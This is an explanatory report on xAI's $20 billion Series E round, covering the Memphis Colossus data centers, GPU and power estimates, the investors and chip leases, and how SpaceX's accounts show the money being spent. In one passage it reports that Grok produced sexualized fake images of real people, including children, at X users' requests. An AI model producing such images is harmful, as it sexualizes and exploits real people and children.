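# How xAI Planned to Spend Its $20 Billion Series E on Grok and the Memphis Data Centers

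## xAI and its Memphis data centers before January 2026

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 with eleven researchers. Its main product is Grok, a family of large language models: programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then write text or code in reply to a request. On January 6, 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from private investors and would spend the money on computing infrastructure, AI products and research. This was its Series E, the fifth of its lettered funding rounds. By then xAI had been building data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, for more than a year and a half.

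Musk helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015 and later left it. He said xAI's purpose was to understand the universe, and the company released its first Grok model in November 2023 to paying subscribers of X, formerly Twitter. Musk also owned X, but it remained a separate company until xAI acquired it for shares on March 28, 2025, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Grok draws on a live stream of about 350 million X posts a day, according to *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the IPO prospectus of SpaceX, the rocket company Musk also runs. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business has since operated as SpaceXAI and, from October 2026, as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

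### Why a model developer needs data centers

A language model requires two kinds of computing, training and inference. During training, computers process a vast body of text and gradually adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts the text well. Inference runs the finished model each time a user asks it something, and continues for as long as people use the product. Both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video game graphics, suit this work because they carry out thousands of small calculations at the same time. xAI buys its GPUs from Nvidia, and the first ones it installed in Memphis were H100s.

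*What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, calculates how long it would take to train Grok 4 on different hardware. Training the model, which xAI released in July 2025, took around 500 trillion trillion operations. The AI processor in a 2024 iPad Pro performs 38 trillion a second and would need some 400,000 years, even if the model fitted into its memory. A single H100 is about fifty times faster and would need 8,000 years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, roughly the size Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, would need 29 days at peak speed, and longer in practice because no real training run sustains the peak. The computing that goes into leading models has also been growing about fivefold a year, so a developer who wants to keep up soon needs a bigger cluster.

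To train a model, the GPUs in a cluster have to work as one machine. Each GPU processes its own share of the data, then exchanges results with the others before the next step begins, so a slow connection leaves thousands of expensive chips waiting. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied both the GPUs and the network for the first Memphis cluster, reported that the network moved data at 95% of the maximum possible rate. It put the figure for standard Ethernet, the usual technology for wiring computers together, at 60%, because streams of data collide. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they explain why companies advertise the size of a single connected cluster as well as the number of GPUs they own.

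Inference is easier to spread across sites than training, because different machines can answer different users. The distance to those users also matters little. A signal takes about 12 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, by Epoch AI's estimate, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand words. Developers can therefore put a data center wherever they can get enough electricity, which is what they tend to run short of.

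The reason is that engineers pack GPUs close together in tall cabinets, or racks, so that the chips can exchange data quickly. One of Nvidia's recent racks holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes. A rack in a data center that does no AI work typically draws about 10 kilowatts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, more than fans can remove from an AI rack, so newer AI data centers pump liquid through metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors through large chillers or cooling towers. Outsiders can see this equipment in satellite images and use it to estimate what goes on inside the buildings.

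### Chips and megawatts

Large data centers usually hold several generations of chips, so a simple chip count is a misleading measure of their computing power. Analysts therefore use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a data center's computing speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates this by dividing the combined peak speed of all the chips by the peak speed of one H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format common in training. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, equals about 2.5 H100s.

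A data center's electricity use is usually measured as IT power, the amount its computing equipment draws at full load, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). This excludes cooling, lighting and losses in the wiring. For every 100 watts drawn by the GPUs, Epoch AI estimates 153 watts for the complete servers, 174 for all IT equipment including the network, and 244 for the whole facility.

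A hypothetical hall with 1,000 H100s and 1,000 B200s has 2,000 chips but counts as about 3,500 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures for Memphis imply roughly 1.4 kilowatts of IT power for each H100 and 2.1 for each B200, so the hall's IT power is about 3.5 megawatts. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to a little under 5 megawatts. The B200s do two and a half times the work of the H100s for one and a half times the electricity, which gives a company short of power a strong reason to buy the newer chip.

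Both measures describe capacity. Actual consumption usually averages 60–80% of it, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

### The first 100,000 GPUs

When Musk wanted a cluster of this size in 2024, he got estimates of up to 24 months for building a new data center, so xAI looked for an empty building instead. It found a 785,000-square-foot factory on Paul R. Lowry Road in southwest Memphis that the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. xAI named the data center Colossus, and it became known as Colossus 1 once there was a second.

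On September 2, 2024, Musk announced on X that a cluster of 100,000 H100s had come online over the weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2024). SpaceX later put the cluster's power at about 130 megawatts, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated history of the site, estimates its IT power at 139 megawatts. The two figures are close enough to suggest that they describe the same equipment.

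xAI was able to build this quickly partly because the factory shell already stood and partly because it brought in mobile gas generators instead of waiting for the local utility to enlarge the site's grid connection. The generators reached the site in June 2024, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. Installation was also fast, and NVIDIA reported that training started 19 days after the first rack arrived.

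The 122 days leave out some early groundwork. Counting back from September 2 gives a start date of May 3, 2024, and xAI's own timeline also starts in May, but satellite images from April 24 already show a new road on the site. xAI had picked Memphis before the local chamber of commerce made the project public in June, although Fortune wrote that it chose the city only that month. It is unclear how many of the chips were working on the day of Musk's post. Epoch AI estimates 25,000 H100-equivalents and 35 megawatts for August 11, and the full 100,000 H100-equivalents for September 2. The second estimate has the same date as Musk's announcement and is probably based on it.

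SpaceX compares the 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center. That benchmark is for projects built on empty land, while xAI started with an existing building, so the comparison overstates xAI's advantage. Even with a month or two added for preparation, the work went several times faster than the schedule xAI had been given. The site was also the largest AI data center in the world for a while. In Epoch AI's ranking by computing capacity, it overtook a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, which had about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

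### Growth to about 230,000 GPUs

In the same post, Musk promised to double the cluster to 200,000 GPUs within a few months, including 50,000 H200s. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as the H100, and Epoch AI counts each one as a single H100-equivalent, though Fortune described it as roughly twice as powerful. The H200 has more memory, 141 gigabytes according to R&D World, compared with 80 in the H100. The extra memory speeds up some work, particularly inference, but counts of H100-equivalents don't include this gain.

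xAI kept the promise, though the date depends on what one counts. In xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company puts the doubling at 92 days, which leads from September 2 to early December 2024. The president of the Greater Memphis Chamber reported around then that Colossus had doubled. Yet the company's timeline on the same page reaches "full scale" only in February 2025, 276 days after groundbreaking. The likeliest explanation is that xAI had the second batch of chips in place by December and needed until February to put it to work. On February 17 the company reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. The page is loose about the chips as well: it gives the number of H100s in the cluster as 200,000 in one place and 180,000 in another, while Epoch AI, which had a breakdown from Musk to go on, lists 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s.

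The last large addition, in the summer of 2025, was 30,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two B200 GPUs, so 30,000 of them would mean 60,000 GPUs. But Epoch AI found that people in the industry usually mean single GPUs when they give such numbers, so it counts 30,000. Counting 60,000 would add about 76,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch's total for the site. Anthropic, the AI company that rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, later gave a figure of over 220,000 GPUs. This supports the lower count, since adding 30,000 to the earlier 200,000 GPUs gives 230,000, while adding 60,000 gives 260,000.

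Epoch AI's estimates for the site run as follows:

| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2024 | 25,000 | 35 MW | First part of the cluster |
| September 2, 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | 100,000 H100s |
| February 17, 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s |
| July 22, 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | 30,000 B200s added |
| September 17, 2025 | 209,000 | 268 MW | Some chillers removed |
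| November 7, 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | Earlier capacity restored |

Epoch AI lowered its estimate of what the site could run in September and October 2025 because xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers. Satellite images show that some of the old equipment was gone before the new equipment was finished. The dip does not mean that chips were removed. Epoch AI also puts the cost of the whole site at $12.9 billion, but it calculated this by multiplying the IT power by a standard price of $38 billion per gigawatt, so the figure is not evidence of what xAI actually paid.

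*xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), an independent September 2025 report from the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, broadly agrees, putting Colossus 1 at roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s, about 30,000 GB200s and some 300 megawatts. SemiAnalysis still considered it the largest fully operational single cluster in the world, leaving aside Google, which trains models across several sites. By Epoch AI's count, it had lost the lead in June, when a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000 H100-equivalents. The rankings differ partly because Epoch AI counts all the AI chips on a site, whether or not they work as one machine. Even by SemiAnalysis's ranking, the lead was not going to last, because the record for the largest site had been doubling every seven months and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all had gigawatt-scale clusters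 under construction.

xAI's answer was Colossus 2, a second and much larger complex, which it began on March 7, 2025 by buying a warehouse of a million square feet elsewhere in Memphis. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected it to cost tens of billions of dollars, and xAI was already spending far more than it earned. In 2025 the AI segment in SpaceX's accounts, which covers Grok, X and the data centers, had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) of $12.7 billion.

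## What the January 2026 statement promised

xAI announced the round in a short post on its website on January 6. xAI (2026) opened with the sum and the investors, went on to a list of the company's achievements in 2025, and explained the use of the money in a single sentence near the end. The $20 billion would "accelerate our world-leading infrastructure buildout", help xAI develop and release AI products for billions of users, and pay for research advancing its mission of "Understanding the Universe".

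Infrastructure is the first and most concrete of these three uses, although xAI gave no number of chips, buildings or megawatts. xAI gave a little more detail about products. Just before the sentence about the money, it wrote that Grok 5 was in training and that it was working on consumer and business products built on Grok, Colossus and X. It did not promise a release date for Grok 5 or state that the Series E would pay for it. For research, xAI named no project or field.

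Most of the post reviews 2025 under six headings. xAI claimed to have the world's largest AI supercomputers, "Colossus I and II", with more than a million H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 can account for little more than a quarter of that total. For the Grok 4 models, xAI pointed to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is pushed toward the attempts that score well. xAI had used an amount of computing for this stage comparable to that for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from text, which is a reason to want more GPUs even if models stop getting larger.

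The other headings cover Grok Voice, which holds spoken conversations in dozens of languages and runs in Tesla cars; Grok Imagine, which makes and edits images and video; the use of Grok to follow events on X; and an audience of about 600 million people a month. The audience figure combines X and the Grok apps, so it includes people who use X but not Grok.

The post did not mention that Grok had generated sexualized fake images of real people, including children, at the request of X users the weekend before. TechCrunch reported this in *xAI says it raised $20B in Series E funding* (Silberling, 2026).

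### What xAI left open

xAI did not divide the $20 billion among the three uses. A company that put $19 billion into chips and $1 billion into everything else would have kept this promise just as well as one that did the reverse. There is no schedule either, and no valuation of the company.

The statement does not mention Tennessee or Memphis. The connection comes from the names Colossus I and II, which appear in the list of past achievements. The sentence about the money refers only to infrastructure, so xAI could have built in another state without breaking its promise. Still, the obvious reading was that it would build in Memphis. A day later, Arroyo and Ludlow's Bloomberg story *Musk’s xAI closed US$20 bil funding with Nvidia backing* reported that the company was buying a third building in the area, which Musk said would bring its computing capacity to almost two gigawatts.

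News reports shortened the plan further. Silberling wrote that xAI would use the funding to continue expanding "its data centers and Grok models". This fairly summarizes the first two uses, since Grok is the company's main AI product, but omits the research. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $20B funding round backed by Nvidia and Cisco* (2026) mentioned only infrastructure. Bowden (2026), in *xAI Raises $20B Series E to Accelerate Product Innovation and Expand*, kept all three uses but described the last as "AI research", which is narrower than research into the universe and probably closer to what an AI company does.

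DataCentreNews UK's *xAI raises USD $20 billion to expand Grok AI platform* (2026) attributed to xAI a claim that Grok 5 would be its most powerful model to date, but xAI had used that phrase about the model already running on X.

### The investors, and the suppliers among them

xAI named eight investors and mentioned that there were others. Six are financial firms: Valor Equity Partners, a longtime backer of Musk's companies; the American asset managers StepStone Group, Fidelity Management & Research and Baron Capital; the Qatar Investment Authority, which is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund; and MGX, a technology investor from Abu Dhabi. xAI did not disclose how much any of them paid.

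The statement called the remaining two, Nvidia and Cisco, "strategic investors". The term usually means a company with a business interest in the firm it funds. Nvidia sells GPUs to xAI, and Cisco makes the networking equipment that connects large clusters. When Nvidia buys xAI shares and xAI spends the money on Nvidia chips, the cash returns to Nvidia as revenue, and Nvidia keeps the shares. Counting those orders as independent demand for GPUs therefore overstates that demand.

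Nvidia had planned to invest as much as $2 billion, according to Arroyo and Ludlow, which was no more than a tenth of the round. xAI was already a large Nvidia customer and would presumably have bought the chips even without its investment. Most of the other named investors had no equipment to sell, so they had to believe that xAI itself was worth the price.

### The target and the valuation

xAI wrote that the round had exceeded a target of $15 billion. Earlier reports had followed a moving figure. In September 2025 a source told Bloomberg that xAI had raised more than $10 billion at a valuation of $200 billion, the subject of Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025). Musk denied that xAI was closing such a round, as TechInformed recalled, while saying that the company planned to add capital. By October the reported total was $20 billion, but this included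 debt.

The best-sourced valuation for the final round is $230 billion, which CNBC reported in November and SiliconANGLE repeated when the round closed. The share price supports it. SpaceX's IPO prospectus gives the Series E price as $75.46 a share, more than double the previous series' $36.56. When SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, it offered eligible employees the same $75.46 in cash for each share. That takeover valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Techzine's *Apollo and xAI close in on $3.4 billion deal for Nvidia chips*. The two valuations are consistent if CNBC's $230 billion is the value before the new money and $250 billion is the value after it. Either way, investors valued xAI at about three times the $80 billion at which it had valued itself in March 2025.

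### Equity or debt

Silberling noted that xAI had not disclosed whether the investments were equity or debt. Debt would be riskier for a company that loses money, because lenders expect interest and repayment even if the chips lose their value first, whereas equity has no repayment date. xAI was already paying 12.5% interest on $3 billion of notes it had issued in June 2025.

The next day, xAI's law firm described the round as equity in the title of a notice on its website, Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Advises xAI in Latest $20 Billion Equity Financing* (2026). The title alone is weak evidence, but the accounts that SpaceX later published support it. xAI had authorized 265 million Series E shares, which at $75.46 each come to almost exactly $20 billion. By December 31, 2025, investors held 179.2 million of them, worth $13.5 billion at that price. In the first quarter of 2026, xAI raised another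 $5.9 billion from 78 million preferred shares, which, judging by the price per share, were almost certainly Series E as well. The total is about $19.4 billion, so the $20 billion round could not have included a large loan.

xAI's announcement used the future tense to describe what the financing would do, but investors had already bought about two-thirds of the shares before the end of 2025.

The shares were redeemable convertible preferred stock. Their owners could exchange them for ordinary shares, and would get their money back before ordinary shareholders if someone bought the company or it closed down. xAI's board could choose to pay a yearly dividend of $3.77 a share, but declared none in 2025. SpaceX lists such stock outside ordinary equity on its balance sheet because a change of control could oblige the company to redeem it. The stock was still much closer to equity than to a loan,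 since it had no fixed repayment date and no compulsory interest. The SpaceX takeover then converted all of it into SpaceX shares.

### Tesla's $2 billion

Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs, agreed after the announcement, on January 16, to buy about $2 billion of Series E stock on the same market terms as the other investors, according to the shareholder update quoted in Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026). Tesla disclosed the deal on January 28, and Mathews (2026), in *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI*, counted it among several surprises for Tesla shareholders that day.

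In November 2025, Tesla shareholders had voted on a nonbinding proposal to invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes were in favor and 916 million against, but the proposal failed because Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, according to Storyboard18's *Tesla to invest $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI*. Some shareholders were already suing Musk for founding xAI, which they considered a breach of his duty to Tesla.

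Tesla never received Series E shares. The purchase needed regulatory approval, and SpaceX bought xAI before the waiting period ended, so Tesla's right to xAI stock became a right to SpaceX stock. The number of shares SpaceX issued to Tesla on March 12 works out to the Series E price. Since the $19.4 billion of preferred stock doesn't include Tesla's purchase, investors probably paid about $21.4 billion in total on Series E terms.

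Like Nvidia, Tesla is also a supplier. In 2025, xAI bought $506 million of Tesla's Megapacks, which are large batteries, and it bought another $269 million in April 2026.

### The chip leases

The doubt about debt was reasonable because the press had for months described a different $20 billion fundraising. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Valor was seeking up to $12 billion to buy Nvidia GPUs and lease them to xAI, a plan summarized in Outlook Business' *xAI in Talks with Valor Equity for $12 B*. In October, Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) described a single round that combined equity with debt. A special purpose vehicle, a company set up for one transaction, would borrow the money, buy the processors and rent them to xAI for Colossus 2 in Memphis. This plan tied the money to Memphis far more directly than xAI's own announcement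 did.

The financing was reportedly split into about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt, but accounts differed on where the equity would go. Arroyo and Ludlow wrote that only the debt would go into the vehicle. *Musk’s xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025) cited a report by the technology publication The Information that both would go there and that xAI could buy the chips when the lease ended. According to the same report, xAI wanted to own most of its data centers, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, but could not fully fund them.

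The vehicle, Valor Compute Infrastructure, existed but was separate from the Series E. It first bought $5.4 billion of equipment, including GB200 GPUs, to lease to an xAI subsidiary. The investment firm Apollo led $3.5 billion of the financing, as tEDmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction* reported, and Nvidia was an anchor investor in the fund. Nvidia also made the GPUs and owned shares in xAI, whose subsidiary leased them. In February 2026 Apollo was close to lending a second vehicle $3.4 billion, according to Techzine.

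SpaceX reports three leases with Valor and books the first two as debt, separately from the Series E stock:

| Lease agreed | Debt recorded | Total payments over the lease |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $4.5 billion at the end of 2025 | $7.0 billion |
| January 2026 | $5.4 billion | $6.6 billion |
| April 2026 | Signed after the latest balance sheet | $6.6 billion |

The first two count as debt because an xAI subsidiary sold the hardware to Valor and leased it back on terms that do not qualify as a sale under accounting rules. SpaceX therefore lists the GPUs as its own assets and records Valor's money as a loan.

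xAI got less protection than Arroyo and Ludlow's account of the structure suggests. They had presented it as a possible model for technology companies that want less exposure to debt, since the GPUs would back the borrowing instead of the company. But xAI guaranteed some of its subsidiary's obligations under the first lease, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees the payments on all three leases, which are due even if the chips earn less than expected.

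Those payments total $20.2 billion. They are a separate obligation from the Series E, and the similar amounts are a coincidence. The subsidiaries had paid $2.8 billion by the end of April 2026. The recipient, Valor, was also the first investor xAI named in its announcement, and Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

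## Where the money went

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, four weeks after xAI announced the Series E. SpaceX paid mostly in its own shares and took on xAI's cash, debts and contracts. The acquisition combined the money from the round with bank loans and revenue from rocket launches and subscriptions to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, so nobody can trace it to particular chips or salaries.

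xAI has no separate accounts either. Because Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, accounting rules treat their deal as a reorganization, not a purchase. SpaceX therefore restated its results back to 2023 as if the companies had always been one. It divides revenue, costs and capital expenditure among three segments: Space, Connectivity (mostly Starlink) and AI. It does not divide cash or debt by segment, so outsiders can see how much the AI business spent but not where the money for each payment came from.

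The AI segment's capital expenditure also includes servers for X, but these add very little to the total. In 2023, when xAI had hardly begun to buy hardware, the whole segment's capital expenditure was $0.5 billion.

### Capital expenditure

| Period | AI segment | All of SpaceX | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.6 billion | $11.2 billion | 50% |
| 2025 | $12.7 billion | $20.7 billion | 61% |
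| January–March 2026 | $7.7 billion | $10.1 billion | 76% |
| April–June 2026 | $15.8 billion | $18.4 billion | 86% |
| July–September 2026 | $16.4 billion | $19.6 billion | 84% |

The AI segment spent more in the second quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. *SpaceX revenue surges to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations* (Gerut, 2026) also gives the second-quarter figures, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) gives the third-quarter total.

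The capital expenditure figures count cash payments, which lag behind SpaceX's purchases. On March 31, SpaceX owed $10.6 billion for property and equipment, up from $7.1 billion three months earlier. It acquired another $2.7 billion of equipment in the first quarter through financing arrangements, which never appeared as a cash purchase. The capital expenditure figures also don't subtract the $1.2 billion in product rebates SpaceX received that quarter. The amounts owed, financed and rebated are for the whole company, and none of the figures separates Memphis from other sites.

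### Losses and the cost of training Grok

The AI segment's operating loss grew from $1.6 billion in 2024 to $6.4 billion in 2025. It was $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and, according to Gerut's August report, $1.26 billion in the second. The segment probably made a profit in the third quarter. Gerut reported in October that SpaceX as a whole earned $2.79 billion from operations, including $2.37 billion from Connectivity, which leaves about $0.4 billion for the AI and Space segments combined. Space had lost roughly half a billion dollars in the previous quarter, so the AI segment was in profit unless Space's results improved by almost a billion. Much of the AI segment's improvement came from renting computing power to other companies.

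Research and development, which includes training Grok, is the segment's largest expense. It rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $5.1 billion in 2025, and reached $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost three times the segment's revenue. SpaceX includes in this category researchers' pay, rented cloud computing, power generation, equipment leases, and depreciation of the processors and network equipment in its data centers.

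Depreciation spreads the price of a long-lived asset over the years the company expects to use it. SpaceX assumes that servers and networking equipment last five to six years, and data center infrastructure 20 to 25. If it pays $1 billion for GPUs that it expects to last five years, the full amount counts as capital expenditure when SpaceX pays it, but does not reduce profit then. Once the chips are running, SpaceX records an expense of $200 million a year. This expense counts as research and development while the chips are used to train Grok, and as cost of revenue while they are used to answer users' questions.

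After five years, the same $1 billion has appeared in the accounts twice, first as spending on data centers and then as the cost of developing models. Adding capital expenditure to research expense would therefore count many of the chips twice. xAI also did not need two separate sums to keep its promise to spend on both infrastructure and Grok, because much of the cost of making Grok is the cost of the machines.

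SpaceX's explanation for the increase in research expense supports this. Of the $3.9 billion added in 2025, $1.7 billion was GPU depreciation, $1.4 billion was cloud computing and other infrastructure, and the remaining $0.8 billion was staff and overhead. In the first quarter of 2026, computing again accounted for about four-fifths of the increase over a year earlier. Research expense also includes ordinary product development, so it covers much more than research into the universe.

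The losses so far reflect only a small part of the cost of construction. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI segment recorded $1.5 billion of depreciation and similar charges while spending $7.7 billion on new assets. Equipment does not start to depreciate until a company puts it into service, and much of SpaceX's was not yet in service. Its construction in progress, which includes such AI hardware, tripled in three months from $4.6 billion to $14.0 billion, while the value of its installed servers and networking equipment rose by only $1.2 billion.

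The rest of the expense will come later. If the segment's entire capital expenditure for the first nine months of 2026 had gone into servers with a five-year life, it would add about $8 billion a year to costs. The actual increase will be smaller because some of the money paid for buildings and power equipment, which last longer. But it could still be larger than SpaceX expects if newer chips make the current ones uneconomic sooner. Servers bought for $1 billion cost $333 million a year if they last three years, two-thirds more than if they last five.

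### How long $20 billion lasts

The AI segment's capital expenditure in the first three quarters of 2026 totaled $39.9 billion, about twice the size of the Series E. If spending was even within each quarter, it passed $20 billion around June 10. First-quarter spending was $7.7 billion, which left $12.3 billion to reach that amount. The second quarter's $15.8 billion works out to $174 million a day, so spending the other $12.3 billion took about 71 days.

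This calculation assumes that the full $20 billion was available on January 1 and reserved for the AI segment's capital expenditure. It leaves out income, salaries and other running costs. The segment's loss before depreciation and share-based pay, which was $0.6 billion in the first quarter, accounts for these better than its operating loss, which includes depreciation on chips that xAI had already paid for. Including the $0.6 billion brings the date forward only to about June 6.

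The starting date matters more. Investors had paid in $13.5 billion before the end of 2025, and xAI was already spending heavily that year, so some of the round may have been spent by then. Spending was also probably rising during the second quarter, which would mean the money lasted longer. Under any of these assumptions, $20 billion was enough for about half a year of construction.

### The cash in the first quarter

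The rest of the Series E money arrived soon after the announcement. All of it except Tesla's $2 billion, which came in March, must have arrived by February 2, when SpaceX exchanged xAI's preferred stock for its own shares.

SpaceX and xAI together had $24.75 billion in cash at the start of the year. By March 31 they had $15.85 billion, although investors and lenders had put in $31 billion in the meantime. The cash flow statement accounts for the difference:

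| January–March 2026 | Effect on cash |
|---|---|
| New borrowing | +$22.7 billion |
| New shares, including Series E and Tesla's purchase | +$8.3 billion |
| Product rebates | +$1.2 billion |
| Operations | +$1.0 billion |
| Repayment of old debt, with penalties | −$19.4 billion |
| Capital expenditure, all segments | −$10.1 billion |
| Purchases of securities | −$7.8 billion |
| Share buybacks | −$4.3 billion |
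| Other | −$0.1 billion |
| Total | −$8.5 billion |

SpaceX also moved about $0.4 billion into restricted accounts, which brings the fall in freely available cash to $8.9 billion.

Most of that fall came from SpaceX moving cash into government securities. It bought $7.8 billion of securities that come due within a year, which accounting rules count as cash only if they mature within three months of purchase. Cash and short-term securities together came to $23.7 billion at the end of March, $1.1 billion less than at the end of December.

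The buybacks included $2.4 billion for current and former xAI employees who sold their shares for cash as part of the takeover. That is about an eighth of what investors other than Tesla had paid for Series E stock, and it fits none of the three uses xAI announced. Because the cash was pooled, the buybacks can't be attributed to Series E investors' money specifically, but the pool had to cover more than construction and research.

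By a rough estimate, without the $21.4 billion from Series E investors and Tesla, the same spending would have left SpaceX with about $2.3 billion at the end of March, less than a month of capital expenditure at its second-quarter pace. SpaceX could have borrowed more or built more slowly, but it could hardly have continued as it did until its share sale in June.

### What paid for construction afterwards

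The largest new source of money in the first quarter, a $20 billion bridge loan from a group of banks, paid little toward data centers. A bridge loan is short-term borrowing that a company expects to replace with more permanent funds. SpaceX took out the loan in March and used $18.9 billion of it to pay off older debt, including $1.2 billion in early-repayment penalties, which left about $1.1 billion for everything else.

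xAI itself had borrowed only about $5 billion of the old debt. The other $12.5 billion was loans to X, mostly from Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Taking on this debt in its takeover of xAI had put SpaceX in technical default on a credit line. SpaceX had borrowed nothing under that line, and the banks waived the default on March 2.

Refinancing was still worthwhile. The old loans cost about $2 billion a year in interest at the effective rates SpaceX gives for the end of 2025, while the new loan costs about $0.9 billion a year at 4.58%. The saving covers the penalties in a little over a year.

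SpaceX's initial public offering in June, its first sale of shares on the stock market, was the successor to the Series E. The company sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion, and they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on June 12. By the estimate above, the AI segment's spending had passed the size of the Series E two days earlier. Not all of the $75 billion was available for construction, because the bridge loan's terms required SpaceX to repay the loan within six months of receiving money from a public offering, or sooner with the proceeds of certain new borrowing.

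SpaceX also sold $25 billion of bonds. In August, Gerut described its resources as a $100 billion cash cushion plus the bond money, but the two figures probably overlap. The $23.7 billion SpaceX had at the end of March and the $75 billion from the share sale total just under $99 billion, and the company used about $16 billion in the second quarter, according to Peers in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*. Without any of the bond money, the total would have been closer to $83 billion.

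Starlink's profits are the third source. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* called Starlink "the cash machine funding everything else", and it was the only profitable part of SpaceX in the second quarter. Starlink's segment, Connectivity, earned about $5.2 billion from operations over the first three quarters of 2026. But that is an eighth of what the AI segment spent on capital assets, and Starlink has to pay for its own satellites first.

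The 2025 accounts allow a fuller comparison. The table takes each segment's earnings before depreciation, share-based pay and one-off charges, and subtracts its capital expenditure:

| Segment, 2025 | Earnings before these charges | Capital expenditure | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | $7.2 billion | $4.2 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Space | $0.7 billion | $3.8 billion | −$3.2 billion |
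| AI | −$1.2 billion | $12.7 billion | −$14.0 billion |

Starlink's surplus was about enough to cover the rocket business's shortfall, leaving nothing for AI. New shareholders and lenders paid for the data centers. This was still largely true in the first half of 2026, although the AI segment's revenue was contributing by the third quarter.

SpaceX can also redirect any of the money in the pool, despite xAI's promise to use the Series E for infrastructure. In its prospectus, SpaceX told investors that it might cut spending on data centers and give the money to other segments if it needed less capacity than expected, or needed it later. So far, AI has instead received a growing share of the total.

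### Investors' objections and SpaceX's reply

SpaceX published its first results as a listed company on August 4. Revenue was well above forecasts and the loss was smaller than expected, yet the shares fell in late trading. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed the fall to capital expenditure, which was $18.4 billion for the quarter, compared with the roughly $13 billion analysts had expected. At that rate SpaceX would spend $73.5 billion in a year, compared with the $48.7 billion analysts had forecast, according to Gerut.

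The main objection was that the money was being spent long before anyone could know what it would earn. Peers compared SpaceX to a young startup because it had used twice as much cash in the quarter as it took in revenue. Condon (2026) reported in *SpaceX races toward Musk’s $1 trillion dream* that investors also worried Musk had oversold the prospects of Grok and space travel.

Spending was probably not the only reason for the fall. Two days after the results, more than 900 million shares became available for sale as an initial ban on selling by early shareholders began to expire. That was more stock than SpaceX had sold in the offering, so investors had reason to expect a lower price regardless of the results. The shares had already dropped by about half from their June peak of $211, while concern about AI spending was also hurting other technology companies.

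Musk answered that the spending would bring growth forward. SpaceX now expected $1 trillion in annual revenue in 2030 instead of 2031, and Musk saw some chance of reaching it in 2029. Gerut noted that even optimistic analysts were forecasting less than half that amount for 2030. Musk's explanation of where the revenue would come from also relied heavily on Starlink's next generation of satellites, which does little to justify spending on data centers. Chief financial officer Bret Johnsen said SpaceX could reach annualized revenue of $100 billion by December, helped by cloud contracts and the planned purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software.

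Johnsen also told analysts to expect similar capital expenditure in each of the next two quarters. Patra and Kapadia (2026), in *SpaceX postQ*, found that analysts had sharply raised their forecasts for both SpaceX's earnings and its spending.

Management had a stronger case after the third quarter. SpaceX reported its first operating profit since listing, and the AI segment's revenue rose from $2.6 billion to $7.6 billion in three months. Capital expenditure also rose, reaching $19.6 billion, slightly more than Johnsen had indicated. Gerut cited figures from Melissa Otto of S&P Global showing that analysts expected it to reach about $70 billion for 2026 and $197 billion in 2028.

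Otto also expected SpaceX's debt to rise almost sevenfold, from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The 2025 figure is too high for debt, which came to $22.9 billion including finance leases. It matches SpaceX's total liabilities at the end of that year, which also include unpaid bills and customer prepayments. If the 2029 forecast uses the same measure, part of the increase would be customer prepayments rather than borrowing.

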